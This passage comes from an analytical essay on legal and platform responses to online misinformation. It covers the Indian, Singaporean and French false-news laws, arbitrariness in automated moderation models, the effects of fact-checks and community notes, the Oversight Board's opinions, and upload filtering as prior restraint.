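A rule can meet this requirement and still leave some hard cases. In *The Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that people must be able to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if they need it. The Court did not demand certainty, because a law without vague terms would be too rigid to adapt to new circumstances.

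### Legal definitions in India, Singapore and France

In April 2023 the Indian government amended its rules for online platforms to require them to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the central government's business that a government fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". The comedian Kunal Kamra and two press associations challenged the amendment. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed about it in January 2024, and a third judge decided the case that September.

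In *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024), the Bombay High Court struck down the amendment on several grounds, including vagueness. The amendment did not define its three key words or say how the unit should apply them, which left the decision to the unit's "unguided discretion". Because "or" separated the terms, the unit could object to a statement as misleading without finding it false. It could also object even if the user had acted honestly.

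Justice Patel, one of the two original judges, had asked what material the unit would rely on, whether the public could see it, and whether anyone would test its accuracy. Patel (2024), in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected Matters*, also pointed out that Indian evidence law has a category for facts that are "not proved", meaning neither proved nor disproved. The nurse's claim would fall into that category on the night she posted it, and the amendment gave the unit no guidance about such claims.

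Justice Gokhale, who would have upheld the amendment, thought that the three words had ordinary dictionary meanings and in context referred to deceptive and patently untrue information. Her view is reasonable for "false", which courts apply in defamation cases without much trouble. "Misleading" is harder to apply, because a statement can be accurate in every detail and still mislead by leaving something out.

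The government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the High Court's judgment, as Bawa (2026) reported in *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*, three judges will hear the appeal, and the court intends to lay down principles for dealing with online misinformation. The Wire's *Apex court urges balance* reports that the government told the court, "when we see it, we know it is fake". Even if officials could recognise false news this way, that would not help users, who have to decide what to post before officials see it.

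Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* defines its terms. A statement of fact is one that a reasonable person would take to be a representation of fact. It is false if it is "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part", either on its own or in context. A minister can order the speaker to attach a correction notice if the minister considers this to be in the public interest, which includes preventing a loss of confidence in the government.

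Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the power to issue these orders in 2021. It applied Singapore's constitution, which lets parliament restrict speech where it considers this "necessary or expedient", a looser standard than the Covenant's. *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*, a summary published by the Singapore Courts, describes how the judges read the definition. An opposition party had written of "a rising proportion" of Singaporean professionals, managers, executives and technicians losing their jobs. The government took this to mean that job losses among local workers in this group had been increasing. These claims are different, since a proportion can rise while the number of people falls.

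Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a correction order can stand if even one reasonable reading of a post is false, as long as an appreciable part of the audience would read it that way. The person who receives the order must also prove that it is wrong. A cautious speaker therefore has to check that every reasonable reading of a post is true, including readings she did not think of. The definition makes clear who decides but does little to help her predict the decision.

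The Singaporean system has one safeguard that the Indian amendment lacked. The minister must identify the false statement and give grounds for calling it false, and a court cannot uphold the order on the basis of another statement in the post, so the speaker knows what she has to answer. But a court cannot replace the minister's view of the public interest with its own, because the Court of Appeal left that judgment to the minister alone.

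France passed a much narrower law in December 2018. In the three months before a national election, a judge may order measures to stop the spread of inaccurate or misleading claims likely to distort the vote. The judge has 48 hours to decide, and can act only if someone is spreading the claims deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means. According to *Law on manipulation of information, validated by the Constitutional Council, is published* (Blocman, 2019), the Constitutional Council approved the law subject to reservations about how judges should interpret it, which exclude opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations. It must also be possible to show objectively that the claim is false, and both its falsity and the risk to the vote must be manifest.

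The French law also uses the word "misleading", but the Council's conditions remove most of the uncertainty. In May 2019 two opposition politicians asked a Paris court to order the removal of a tweet in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that protesters had attacked a hospital. The court refused because, although Castaner had exaggerated, protesters had entered the hospital grounds, and nobody had shown that the tweet was spreading by artificial means.

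Because the law is so precise, it covers very little. It would not apply to the man who invented the story about a closed polling station if he posted it once from his own account, because he would not be using artificial means to spread it.

A law that is clearer for people can also be harder for software to apply, because the text of a post may not reveal its intent or likely effect on a vote. Mala, in *Digital Gatekeepers*, recommends separating kinds of "fake news" by intent, harm and legal status, because treating them as one category leads to both unjustified censorship and poor protection. She also argues, in discussing incitement to hatred, that a person is needed to judge intent, context and likely harm. Software is better suited to another part of the French definition, since it can detect networks of automated accounts. A platform could use it to find suspicious campaigns and leave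 the remaining conditions to the judge.

### Whether a user can predict what a platform will do

A company's policy does not have to pass the legality test, although Kaye proposed that companies hold themselves to the same standard. TikTok's policy is a useful example because it includes an unusually specific rule, a ban on incorrect claims that a basic necessity has run out.

Someone who invents a story that a town has no drinking water can predict that TikTok will remove it. The nurse would find it harder to predict what will happen to her video. Her claim is correct, so under the policy as written TikTok should leave the video up. But the policy does not explain how TikTok decides that a claim is incorrect when no fact-checker has looked into it. Under its guidelines, TikTok has also kept unverified claims about unfolding emergencies out of its recommended feed, so her video would most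 likely stay up but few people would see it. She could work this out only by reading the guidelines closely, and she still would not know who could verify her claim or how long that would take.

Small changes in wording make the outcome less predictable. Suppose a porter at the hospital posts, "I heard we're almost out of oxygen", and a patient's son posts, "Has the hospital run out of oxygen?" Read literally, the rule about necessities covers neither post, because the porter is repeating hearsay about a shortage that has not happened yet and the son is asking a question. A moderator worried about panic could still remove both under the general ban on harmful misinformation. The specific rule guides users fairly well, but the general ban gives moderators much of the freedom that the Bombay High Court objected to in the Indian amendment.

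### The rule that the software applies

Even if the nurse understood the policy perfectly, the software might apply a different rule to her post. In the earlier example, where her post scored 0.84, the rule it applied was "demote any post that this model scores above 0.80". The model calculates the score from millions of learned weights, which are numbers adjusted during training until the model's outputs fit the examples. Nobody, including the engineers who trained the model, can read those weights as a statement of what users may say.

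Secrecy is only part of the problem. Drivers cannot inspect the software in a speed camera either, but they know the speed limit, and the camera measures what the limit restricts. The nurse knows whether her hospital has oxygen, but not how closely her post resembles an old rumour, and TikTok's policy does not forbid that resemblance. A system that retrieves evidence and compares it with her claim comes closer to applying the policy.

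The company can also change the rule it enforces without changing its written policy. If it lowers its removal threshold during an epidemic, the nurse has no way of finding out.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chance also affects which posts a model flags. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado et al., 2024) measured this effect in models that detect toxic language but did not test models that detect falsehoods.

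The researchers took the most accurate of eight widely downloaded toxicity detectors and trained its underlying model 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that performed worse than the original detector. The other 35 were about equally accurate, so a company would have had no good reason to prefer one of them.

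At least two of the 35 models gave conflicting answers for 34.2% of the test posts. The researchers repeated the experiment with another detector, which they trained 20 times. They kept 16 versions, which conflicted on 23.9% of posts. Computer scientists use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models that perform equally well on average make different decisions about the same item.

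The 34% figure includes every post on which even one of the 35 models disagreed with the others, so testing more models can raise it but not lower it. Gomez and colleagues calculated that two randomly chosen models disagreed much less often, 8.3% of the time for the first detector and 6.9% for the other.

| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Versions trained | 40 | 20 |
| Versions kept as equally accurate | 35 | 16 |
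| Posts on which any two versions conflicted | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

On a typical disputed post, about five of the 35 models disagreed with the other 30. A company that replaced one version of the first detector with another would therefore change its decision on about one post in twelve, not one in three.

The test posts were also difficult. They came from four collections, several of which researchers had designed to challenge such software, for instance by including implied insults. The original detector correctly classified 83% of the posts in one collection but only 58% to 68% in the others. Models that make so many errors can easily classify the same post differently, and they would probably do so less often with ordinary posts.

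The same effect could occur with false news. One version of a model might score the nurse's post at 0.82 and another at 0.78, so only the first score would lead to removal at a threshold of 0.80. The study gives no estimate of how often this would happen, and the models it used are small and old by current standards. A company that gives a large language model a written policy may not train its own detector, but its choice of model version and instruction wording could also affect borderline posts.

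### Whether the disagreement makes removal arbitrary

Gomez and colleagues compare the models to judges who flip coins. They argue that a restriction on speech must follow from a rule. When equally accurate models disagree about a post, nothing in the rule explains why the company used a model that removes it instead of one that leaves it up. The user's freedom of expression then depends on a random seed. She cannot discover or challenge this, because the conflict appears only when someone compares several models. On this view, the removal is arbitrary even if it is correct. The conflicts were also unevenly distributed, with the first detector's versions disagreeing on about 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of those attacking women or men.

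The comparison with a coin is somewhat exaggerated. If every model had flipped a fair coin on each disputed post, two models would have disagreed on half of them, but they disagreed on a quarter. A company also normally uses one version of a model at a time, so two people who post the same words on the same day should get the same result. But that consistency does not give the person whose post was removed a reason for the removal, which Gomez and colleagues say is missing.

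Defenders of automated moderation can reply that people disagree too. Patel and Gokhale read the same three words and reached opposite conclusions. Before the Court of Appeal ruled, two High Court judges in Singapore disagreed about whether the speaker or the minister had to prove the case. If disagreement made a decision arbitrary, court decisions would also fail the legality requirement.

Gomez and colleagues answer that judges disagree because they interpret the law differently, whereas the models disagreed because of random events in training. The models disagreed more about posts that had divided the human labellers, but this randomness also led them to disagree about some posts on which the labellers were unanimous.

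This answer works well against the comparison with courts, because the Indian judges explained their reasoning at length, a third judge examined both opinions, and the Supreme Court can now correct all three. It works less well against the comparison with human moderators, who seldom explain their decisions to users. The nurse cannot choose which moderator sees her post, and a tired or badly trained one may remove it for a reason as arbitrary as a random seed. The legality requirement counts against any removal that nobody can justify under the published rule, whether a person or software made it.

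### How companies could meet the requirement

A company could do much to fix these problems without making its model readable. It would need to publish the criteria the software is supposed to apply, including what evidence shows that a claim is false and what happens to claims that nobody can verify yet. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to describe their moderation tools, including algorithmic decision-making, in clear language. Publishing the exact threshold would help spammers more than the nurse, who cannot calculate her own score. She would learn more from a collection of borderline posts with the company's decision on each, similar to the "case law" Kaye proposed.

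Users also need to know how often the software misapplies the published rule in each language. Gomez and colleagues cite a proposal that developers report how often equally good models disagree, just as they report error rates. They also cite a proposal to have several versions of the software vote. If the vote were 30 to five, a different choice of versions would usually give the same result, and the company could send near-even votes to a person. Voting would make decisions more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, because models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

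Model versions should also be stable. A company has to update its models, but it can record which version and threshold it used in each case, test a new version on its published examples before using it, and announce any change that would alter the results. Lowering the threshold in an emergency would then require public notice, like any other change to the rules.

Finally, the company should explain its decision in terms of the rule. In the statement of reasons that the DSA requires, "similar to known misinformation" would tell the nurse only what the software detected. A proper reason would identify the claim, the evidence against it and the rule it broke. A language model can easily write a convincing explanation for a decision that another system made on different grounds, so the decision must depend on whether the stated reason is correct. Singapore's courts offer a useful precedent,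 because the validity of an order there depends on the statement that the minister identified. Under the same principle, a platform would have to produce evidence that the nurse's hospital still had oxygen that night. Without that evidence, it would have to restore her post, even if the score was still 0.84.

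## Choosing between removal, reduced reach, labels and notes

A platform with good evidence that a post is false can delete it, show it to fewer people, attach a warning, or let other users add context. Governments, and companies that follow Kaye's proposal, must choose a restriction that is necessary and proportionate.

Whoever applies the requirement has to ask whether the measure reduces the harm, whether a milder measure would work as well and, if not, whether the harm averted justifies the harm to expression. Suppose an official orders a platform to remove the invented story about a closed polling station. If the order comes after the vote, removal does no good. If it comes two days before, a correction from the electoral authority might reach the same voters. If a correction would come too late, the official must still weigh the votes that removal would save against the harm to people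 who discuss the story, including anyone trying to rebut it.

It makes more sense to ask whether a milder measure would reduce the harm enough than whether it would work as well as removal. Removal nearly always cuts exposure more than a label does, so requiring equal effectiveness would almost always rule out labels.

### Removal

Removing posts stops people from seeing them but may not change what people believe. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run jointly with Meta, that tested this. For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers kept posts from sources that repeatedly published falsehoods out of the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 volunteers. The posts stayed on the platform, so the experiment tested something between removal and severe demotion.

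The volunteers' exposure to these sources fell by about 70%. But none of the ten outcomes the researchers tracked on each platform changed, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney. The outcomes included belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and political polarisation.

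The experiment was a weak test of removal in some respects. On Facebook it removed only about three of the 250 posts a user saw each day, and Meta was already using 63 emergency measures to limit false news around the election. The researchers also counted a source as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had caught it at least twice. The result still weakens the case for removing posts to improve people's beliefs in general, but it has little bearing on posts that give a false closing time for a polling station, which do harm if even one voter believes them for a day.

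Removal also affects only the posts a platform detects. UTS cites an estimate that misleading posts about COVID-19 vaccines not flagged by fact-checkers had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. A platform could try to remove the unflagged posts too, but it would have to judge many more borderline claims and would make more mistakes.

Some platforms go further and remove the accounts of people who spread falsehoods. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* describes the research on such bans as inconsistent. Some studies found that banned users moved to less regulated platforms, where they saw more radical material. A ban also blocks all of the person's future lawful posts, so it needs a stronger justification than removing one post.

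### Reduced reach and hidden demotion

Demotion interferes with expression more as the post loses more readers. Cutting a post's audience by a fifth does much less harm than deleting the post. But cutting the audience of the nurse's warning by 99% on the night the oxygen runs out has almost the same effect as deleting it.

Outsiders often cannot measure how much a post's reach is reduced. According to Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement*, Meta uses a "false" rating as a signal to show a post to fewer people but has not disclosed exactly how this works.

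Defenders of quiet demotion can argue that it is milder than removal because the post stays up and anyone who looks for it can still read it. They can also argue that notifying authors would help networks of fake accounts learn to avoid detection. This second argument justifies secrecy towards fake accounts, but not towards real users, such as a nurse posting under her own name.

Demotion is milder than removal when the platform tells the author and lets her contest it, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. Without notice, it can be worse, especially for urgent posts that will be useless by the time anyone notices the problem. Suppose a platform wrongly judges a resident's warning to her city to be false. If it removes the warning and tells her, she can appeal or call a newspaper. If it demotes the warning secretly, she may believe that the whole city has seen it. The platform is also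 less likely to discover its mistake, because she won't know to complain.

### Warning labels and fact-checks

A warning label is meant to change how people read a post without removing it or reducing its reach. In 2024 the psychologists Cameron Martel and David Rand combined the results of 21 experiments, in which 14,133 participants saw true and false headlines with or without warnings. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Even among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least, belief fell by 13% and willingness to share by 17%.

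These participants judged headlines in a survey, and people may behave differently when scrolling through a feed. The labels were also on headlines that were actually false. A wrong label does more damage if readers believe it. If patients believe a mistaken warning on the nurse's post, they may travel to a hospital that has no oxygen.

Cage, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, studied fact-checks on Facebook. One of the researchers worked for 18 months as a fact-checker at Agence France-Presse and recorded 944 false or doubtful stories the team discussed. The researchers compared the stories the team checked with similar ones it did not check. Fact-checks reduced the circulation of misinformation by about 8%, and the whole effect came from stories rated "false" rather than those given milder ratings. People also deleted more than twice as many posts about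 the checked stories, and those who had posted them became less likely to share misinformation later.

The 8% reduction combines the effects of the label, the demotion that came with it and the authors' own deletions, so it cannot show whether a label alone would have been enough. The comparison may also be imperfect. Indicator reports that the team left out some stories because it could not find definitive evidence, and these may spread differently from stories that are easy to refute.

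Fact-checkers often cite a more impressive number from Meta, that 95% of users choose not to click through to a post once it carries a fact-checker's warning (European Fact-Checking Standards Network, 2026). We can't tell how much of this the warning caused without knowing how many users would have clicked if there had been no warning.

### How community notes require agreement

Community notes let users write the corrections. On X, which introduced the system as Twitter, participants propose a note on a post and others rate whether it is helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites research showing that participants are more likely to criticise posts by political opponents and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful.

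X therefore uses a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that people with different views both find helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, describe the technique as matrix factorisation. In the basic version, the software tries to predict each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, by adding four terms:

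predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software receives no information about the raters' politics. It adjusts the numbers until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible, and people who tend to rate notes the same way end up with similar viewpoint numbers. If a note's support comes mostly from one side, the slant term accounts for it. Only support from both sides raises the helpfulness number much, and X displays a note when that number is high enough.

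Suppose 100 equally generous people rate two notes. Eighty of them have a viewpoint of +1 and twenty have a viewpoint of −1, and the overall average is 0.3. Both notes receive 80 helpful ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 80 people at +1 | 80 | 64 |
| Helpful ratings from the 20 people at −1 | 0 | 16 |
| Slant | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one. For Note B, it gives 0.8 for both. X's original cut-off was 0.4, so it would have displayed only Note B. (The real software also pulls all the numbers towards zero, to stop a handful of ratings from producing a high score.)

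The Community Notes algorithm finds whatever division best explains the ratings, which may not be the one that matters most in a country. An expert consulted for the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion published in March 2026, pointed out that the division could concern memes or a football star. Two rival groups may also agree because they share a prejudice against a third. The Board cites research finding that 5% to 20% of raters can block a helpful note if they coordinate.

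Agreement does not prove that a note is true either. People of every political view might remember the old rumour about oxygen and approve a note calling the nurse's post false, although none of them knows what is in the hospital's storeroom.

### What community notes achieve on X

Two large studies estimated how much notes reduce the spread of misleading posts. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, collected 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched posts with displayed notes to similar posts without them, and compared how reposting changed after the note appeared. Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a displayed note. They compared each of these with a combination of several posts without a displayed note that, together,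 had spread in the same way until the note appeared.

| | Change after the note appeared | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts (Chuai and colleagues) | −61.2% | −14.9% |
| Reposts (Slaughter and colleagues) | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes (Slaughter and colleagues) | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies (Slaughter and colleagues) | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views (Slaughter and colleagues) | −13.5% | −5.5% |

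Notes reduce total reposts much less because they arrive late. In the larger study, half of the reposts a noted post received in its first 36 hours came within about six hours, while the median note took 18 hours to appear. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes would have cut total reposts by 52.3% if they had all appeared two hours after the post. Notes also had a weaker effect on political posts and posts from influential accounts, where a correction may matter most.

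Neither study assigned notes at random, and posts whose notes win agreement may differ from those whose notes do not. Both teams ran placebo tests that found no sign of this problem. X's own randomised test supports their findings. People who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025).

Notes also raised by 94.3% the odds that authors deleted their misleading posts. Voluntary deletion interferes less with expression than removal does, at least when the note is accurate. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no sign that authors became more careful afterwards. The AFP study on Facebook did find that they became more careful, perhaps because a "false" rating there carried a penalty.

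### Meta's replacement of its American fact-checkers

Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025 and replaced it with community notes. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" but gave no evidence, according to Indicator. In surveys cited by Chuai and colleagues, 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats also thought fact-checkers were biased. This distrust could make people less willing to accept fact-checkers' verdicts, but it does not show that the verdicts were wrong.

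Meta built its notes system from X's published algorithm. A note does not affect a post's distribution or its author's earnings, whereas a "false" rating from a fact-checker can reduce the post's reach. Notes are therefore the milder measure in a proportionality assessment, but it is much less clear that they are as effective.

Meta published only 900 notes in the first six months (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). By September 2026 the total had passed 50,000. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) compares this with the 49.3 million pieces of content that carried a fact-check label in the EU in 2025. Mündges coordinates EFCSN, whose members include fact-checking organisations, but the figures come from Meta.

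The gap exists largely because software copies fact-checkers' labels to matching posts, while users must write and rate a separate note for every copy of a false post. But a platform that copies labels could also attach an old verdict to the nurse's true warning. Notes reach far fewer false posts, but they avoid repeating one mistaken match thousands of times.

*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports Meta's claim that, on a given day, it labels twice as many American posts with notes as it did under the fact-checking programme. The claim presumably leaves out labels that software copied, because UTS puts the number of labelled items at about 180 million in 2020, or nearly half a million a day, while 50,000 notes in a year and a half is fewer than 100 a day.

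Mantzarlis, who helped set up Meta's fact-checking programme, looked at Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X that the bureau had checked. Meta replied that its notes programme is newer than X's and needs time. The low figure shows that notes have not taken over the fact-checkers' work, though users may be annotating other posts that are also important.

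### The Oversight Board's opinions of 2023 and 2026

The Oversight Board has twice advised Meta on whether milder measures can deal with misinformation. In 2022 Meta asked whether it should stop removing false claims about COVID-19 and use labels or demotion instead. By that July it had removed 27 million posts for such claims and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal. The Board said in April 2023 that Meta could keep removing about 80 claims while the World Health Organization's global emergency lasted, because these claims were likely to contribute directly to imminent and significant physical harm. But it told Meta to reassess each claim, since the science and the danger could change. The emergency ended two weeks later, and Meta soon dropped the rules in countries that had no emergency of their own.

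Meta still removes falsehoods that are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. The Oversight Board's 2026 opinion concerns falsehoods below that threshold. In November 2025, Meta asked the Board which countries, if any, it should leave out when it introduced notes outside the United States. Meta did not ask whether notes were better than fact-checking, and the Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion.

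The Board welcomed notes as a proportionate measure because they add speech instead of restricting it, but it had "serious doubts" about whether they could deal with misinformation linked to harm. Meta had given it little public data, so it relied mainly on studies of X. One study looked at misleading posts for which participants had proposed accurate notes, and found that X never displayed the notes on 74% of them. Another found that X displayed only 8.3% of proposed notes, after an average of 26 hours. During the 2024 riots in Southport, England, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note. Meta reported in September 2025 that it published about 6% of proposed notes.

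The Oversight Board named no countries, but it advised Meta not to launch notes, at least initially, in several kinds of country:

- those with repressive governments and weak civil societies, until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities
- those with a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks
- those in a crisis or a long-running conflict
- those with persistent obstacles to internet access
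- those approaching or holding a major election, if testing shows that Meta's safeguards are inadequate

It also recommended a delay where Meta could not support the languages people use, and extreme caution where several overlapping divisions drive political violence. Notes can themselves cause harm in such places, because a government might identify and punish contributors, or majority groups might agree on a note that endangers a minority. Authors could not appeal against a note, although Meta was considering letting them request more ratings.

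Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated on 5 June 2026, that it was implementing the Board's recommendation "in part". It promised to consider the criteria and update the Board as it expanded, but did not commit to leaving out any country. On 9 September it announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta hopes that notes will end the need for its fact-checking programme there, but it gave no date. During the test, only participants will see the notes, and fact-checking will continue.

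The next day the Oversight Board (2026) said that some of these countries had the risk factors it had described. It also said that it had not received Meta's first report on its criteria. It urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often cite fact-checkers. This was firmer than its position in March, when it made no recommendation about keeping fact-checkers.

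The two opinions are consistent. In 2023 the Board allowed removal because it was not convinced that milder measures would prevent serious harm during an emergency. In 2026 it preferred a milder measure for less dangerous posts but wanted evidence that the measure worked. Neither opinion supports removing a post just because notes are too slow. Meta can still use labels, fact-checks and demotion on a post that falls below its threshold for removal.

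### Choosing which errors to make

All these measures depend on judgments that will sometimes be wrong. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that moderating at scale means choosing which errors to make. No platform deciding millions of cases a day can avoid both wrongful removals and missed violations. Douek wants companies to make this choice openly and justify it for each kind of content. They might accept more wrongful removals to stop child abuse images than to stop exaggerated health claims.

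A simple formula illustrates the choice. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, H the harm that the platform averts by acting on a post that does, and C the cost of acting wrongly on a post that does not. The platform should act when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Rearranged, this means p must exceed C/(C + H). If a wrongful removal does four times as much harm as a rightful one prevents, the threshold is 0.8. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can measure the harm from a silenced warning and the harm from a missed vote on the same scale.

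The formula helps explain when an emergency justifies a lower threshold. False claims about oxygen may do more harm during an epidemic, which raises H, but true warnings about oxygen also become more valuable, which raises C. If both double, the threshold stays at 0.8, so the greater danger of false posts does not by itself justify a company in lowering it.

A post can also pass the threshold for removal when a label would be better. Suppose removal averts 10 units of harm if the post is false and causes 40 if it is true, while a label averts 4 if the post is false and causes 2 if it is true. If the probability that the nurse's post is false really is 0.84, removal has an expected net benefit of 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 40, or 2.0, and a label has an expected net benefit of 0.84 × 4 − 0.16 × 2, or about 3.0. Removal is better only if the probability is above about 0.86.

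Even as an illustration, the formula makes removal look better than it is, for two reasons. First, it needs a true probability, but a raw score may overstate the chance that a post is false, especially in a language the software handles badly. A company would therefore need separate thresholds for different languages. Second, the formula counts no loss to expression when the platform removes a post that does break the rule. *Salov* shows that there is a loss, because people have an interest in discussing claims that turn out to be false. A better estimate of H would subtract that loss.

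### Whether rights allow decisions based on probability

Many human rights lawyers would object to the whole approach. The UN Human Rights Committee requires governments to show a specific threat, but a probability describes a group of similar posts rather than the nurse's post in particular. If 84 of the 100 people in a football stand got in without paying, a court would not fine one of them on that fact alone. In the same way, the nurse's right to speak should not depend on how many other people have lied about oxygen.

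Supporters of Douek's approach can reply that every alternative also produces errors. Human reviewers make mistakes, and a platform that leaves every post online until someone has investigated it has chosen to let some false posts circulate in the meantime. The law sometimes accepts general rules even though they produce hard cases. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, even though the ban stopped a harmless advertisement by an animal rights group. The Court accepted that judging each advertisement separately could lead to uncertainty and arbitrary decisions.

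That case is only of limited help. The animal rights group could know in advance that the ban covered its advertisement, whereas the nurse cannot know her score. The ban also depended on what the advertisement was, not on its resemblance to others. The Court split nine to eight, even though the ban left the group free to campaign in newspapers, in the street and online.

The reply is strongest for mild measures that a platform can quickly reverse. A high score could justify labelling the nurse's claim as unconfirmed, which would be accurate even if her hospital has run out of oxygen. It could also justify putting her post at the front of the queue for human review. It is a much weaker reason to delete the post before anyone has looked at it, and no reason to fine her.

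## Filtering posts before they are published

When software blocks a post during upload, nobody can read it, whereas some people may already have read a post that a platform deletes an hour after publication. Lawyers call a measure that stops speech before publication a prior restraint, and human rights law treats it more strictly than a penalty that follows publication.

### Why the law is stricter before publication

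Prior restraints include licences for books and newspapers, film censorship boards, and court injunctions. In *The digital prior restraint*, Vargas Penagos (2025) explains that they are dangerous because speakers must apply for a licence or ask a court to lift an injunction before they can publish, and because the official or judge must guess what harm the words would do. In *Avagyan*, the European Court of Human Rights could see that one person had liked the salon owner's comment and another had contradicted it, which a censor could not have known before publication.

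Some scholars doubt that it matters so much whether a restriction comes before or after publication. Vargas Penagos cites the American law professor John Jeffries, who argued in 1983 that the doctrine of prior restraint concerns the form of a restriction and not its substance. A seven-year prison sentence deters people more than a blocked post does. But mistakes are harder to notice when posts are blocked before publication, because readers cannot complain about losing a post they never knew existed.

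In *Olmedo Bustos v. Chile* (2001), the Inter-American Court held that Chile violated the American Convention's ban on prior censorship by prohibiting the film *The Last Temptation of Christ*. The Convention's exception for protecting children did not justify the prohibition, which also stopped adults from seeing the film.

The European Convention does not ban prior censorship. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the British government had obtained injunctions to stop two newspapers from publishing material from a former intelligence officer's memoirs. The European Court held that prior restraints call for "the most careful scrutiny", especially for news, which can lose all its value after even a short delay. It found the injunctions justified only until the book came out in the United States. The Court has since applied the same scrutiny to online publications. In *Sanchez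 v. France* (2023), however, it said that some later moderation or automatic filtering was desirable for finding clearly unlawful comments quickly.

A law ordering platforms to block false news at upload would almost certainly violate the American Convention, but a government could try to justify such a law under the European Convention.

### Upload blocks, fast removals and repeat uploads

Blocking posts at upload is the clearest modern example of prior restraint. According to TikTok's transparency report for late 2024, quoted by Vargas Penagos, software reviews uploads first, with the aim of finding violations before other people see them. Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression*, call this kind of automatic pre-judging "the very definition of prior restraint".

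There are two arguments against calling filtering "prior restraint". The first is that a filter lets most posts through within seconds, whereas a licensing board makes every author wait. The second is that the filter usually belongs to a company rather than the state. In *Automation in Moderation*, Bloch-Wehba (2020) borrows the phrase "digital prior restraint" from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who uses it for cases where states threaten platforms with liability unless they block speech. Balkin concedes that even this is not technically the same as classic prior restraint.

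The filter's speed does not help a user whose post it wrongly blocks, because she has to appeal and wait. In the last quarter of 2024, Meta restored 1.39 million pieces of Facebook content it had removed for nudity, more than nine in ten of them only after an appeal, according to company figures that Vargas Penagos cites. The point about ownership is stronger, because a company that filters by choice does not breach a treaty that binds only states. A state may still have a positive obligation to protect users from unjustified blocking.

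When a platform removes a post seconds after it appears, it makes more sense to ask whether the post had a realistic chance of reaching its audience than whether it was formally published. Formally, the removal is a later sanction, because the platform did publish the post. The argument for this formal test is that the line has to fall somewhere, and if two seconds count as "before publication", it is hard to say why two hours should not. But under that test, a platform could turn its filter into a removal tool by publishing each post for two seconds before scanning it, and readers would notice no difference.

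Vargas Penagos uses a wider definition that includes any preventive restriction before a final ruling on whether the speech is legal. Taken literally, this would cover nearly everything platforms remove, because courts rule on almost none of it. The term would then no longer distinguish the restrictions that keep readers from seeing a post at all.

Blocking re-uploads of content that someone has already judged is easier to defend. The first copy was public, so the decision was based on its actual words, and if a court made the decision, the speaker may have had a hearing. While the EU was drafting the Digital Services Act, the European Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed banning automated upload filtering except to detect bots and content that a court or qualified staff had already classed as manifestly illegal. The final Act contains no such ban.

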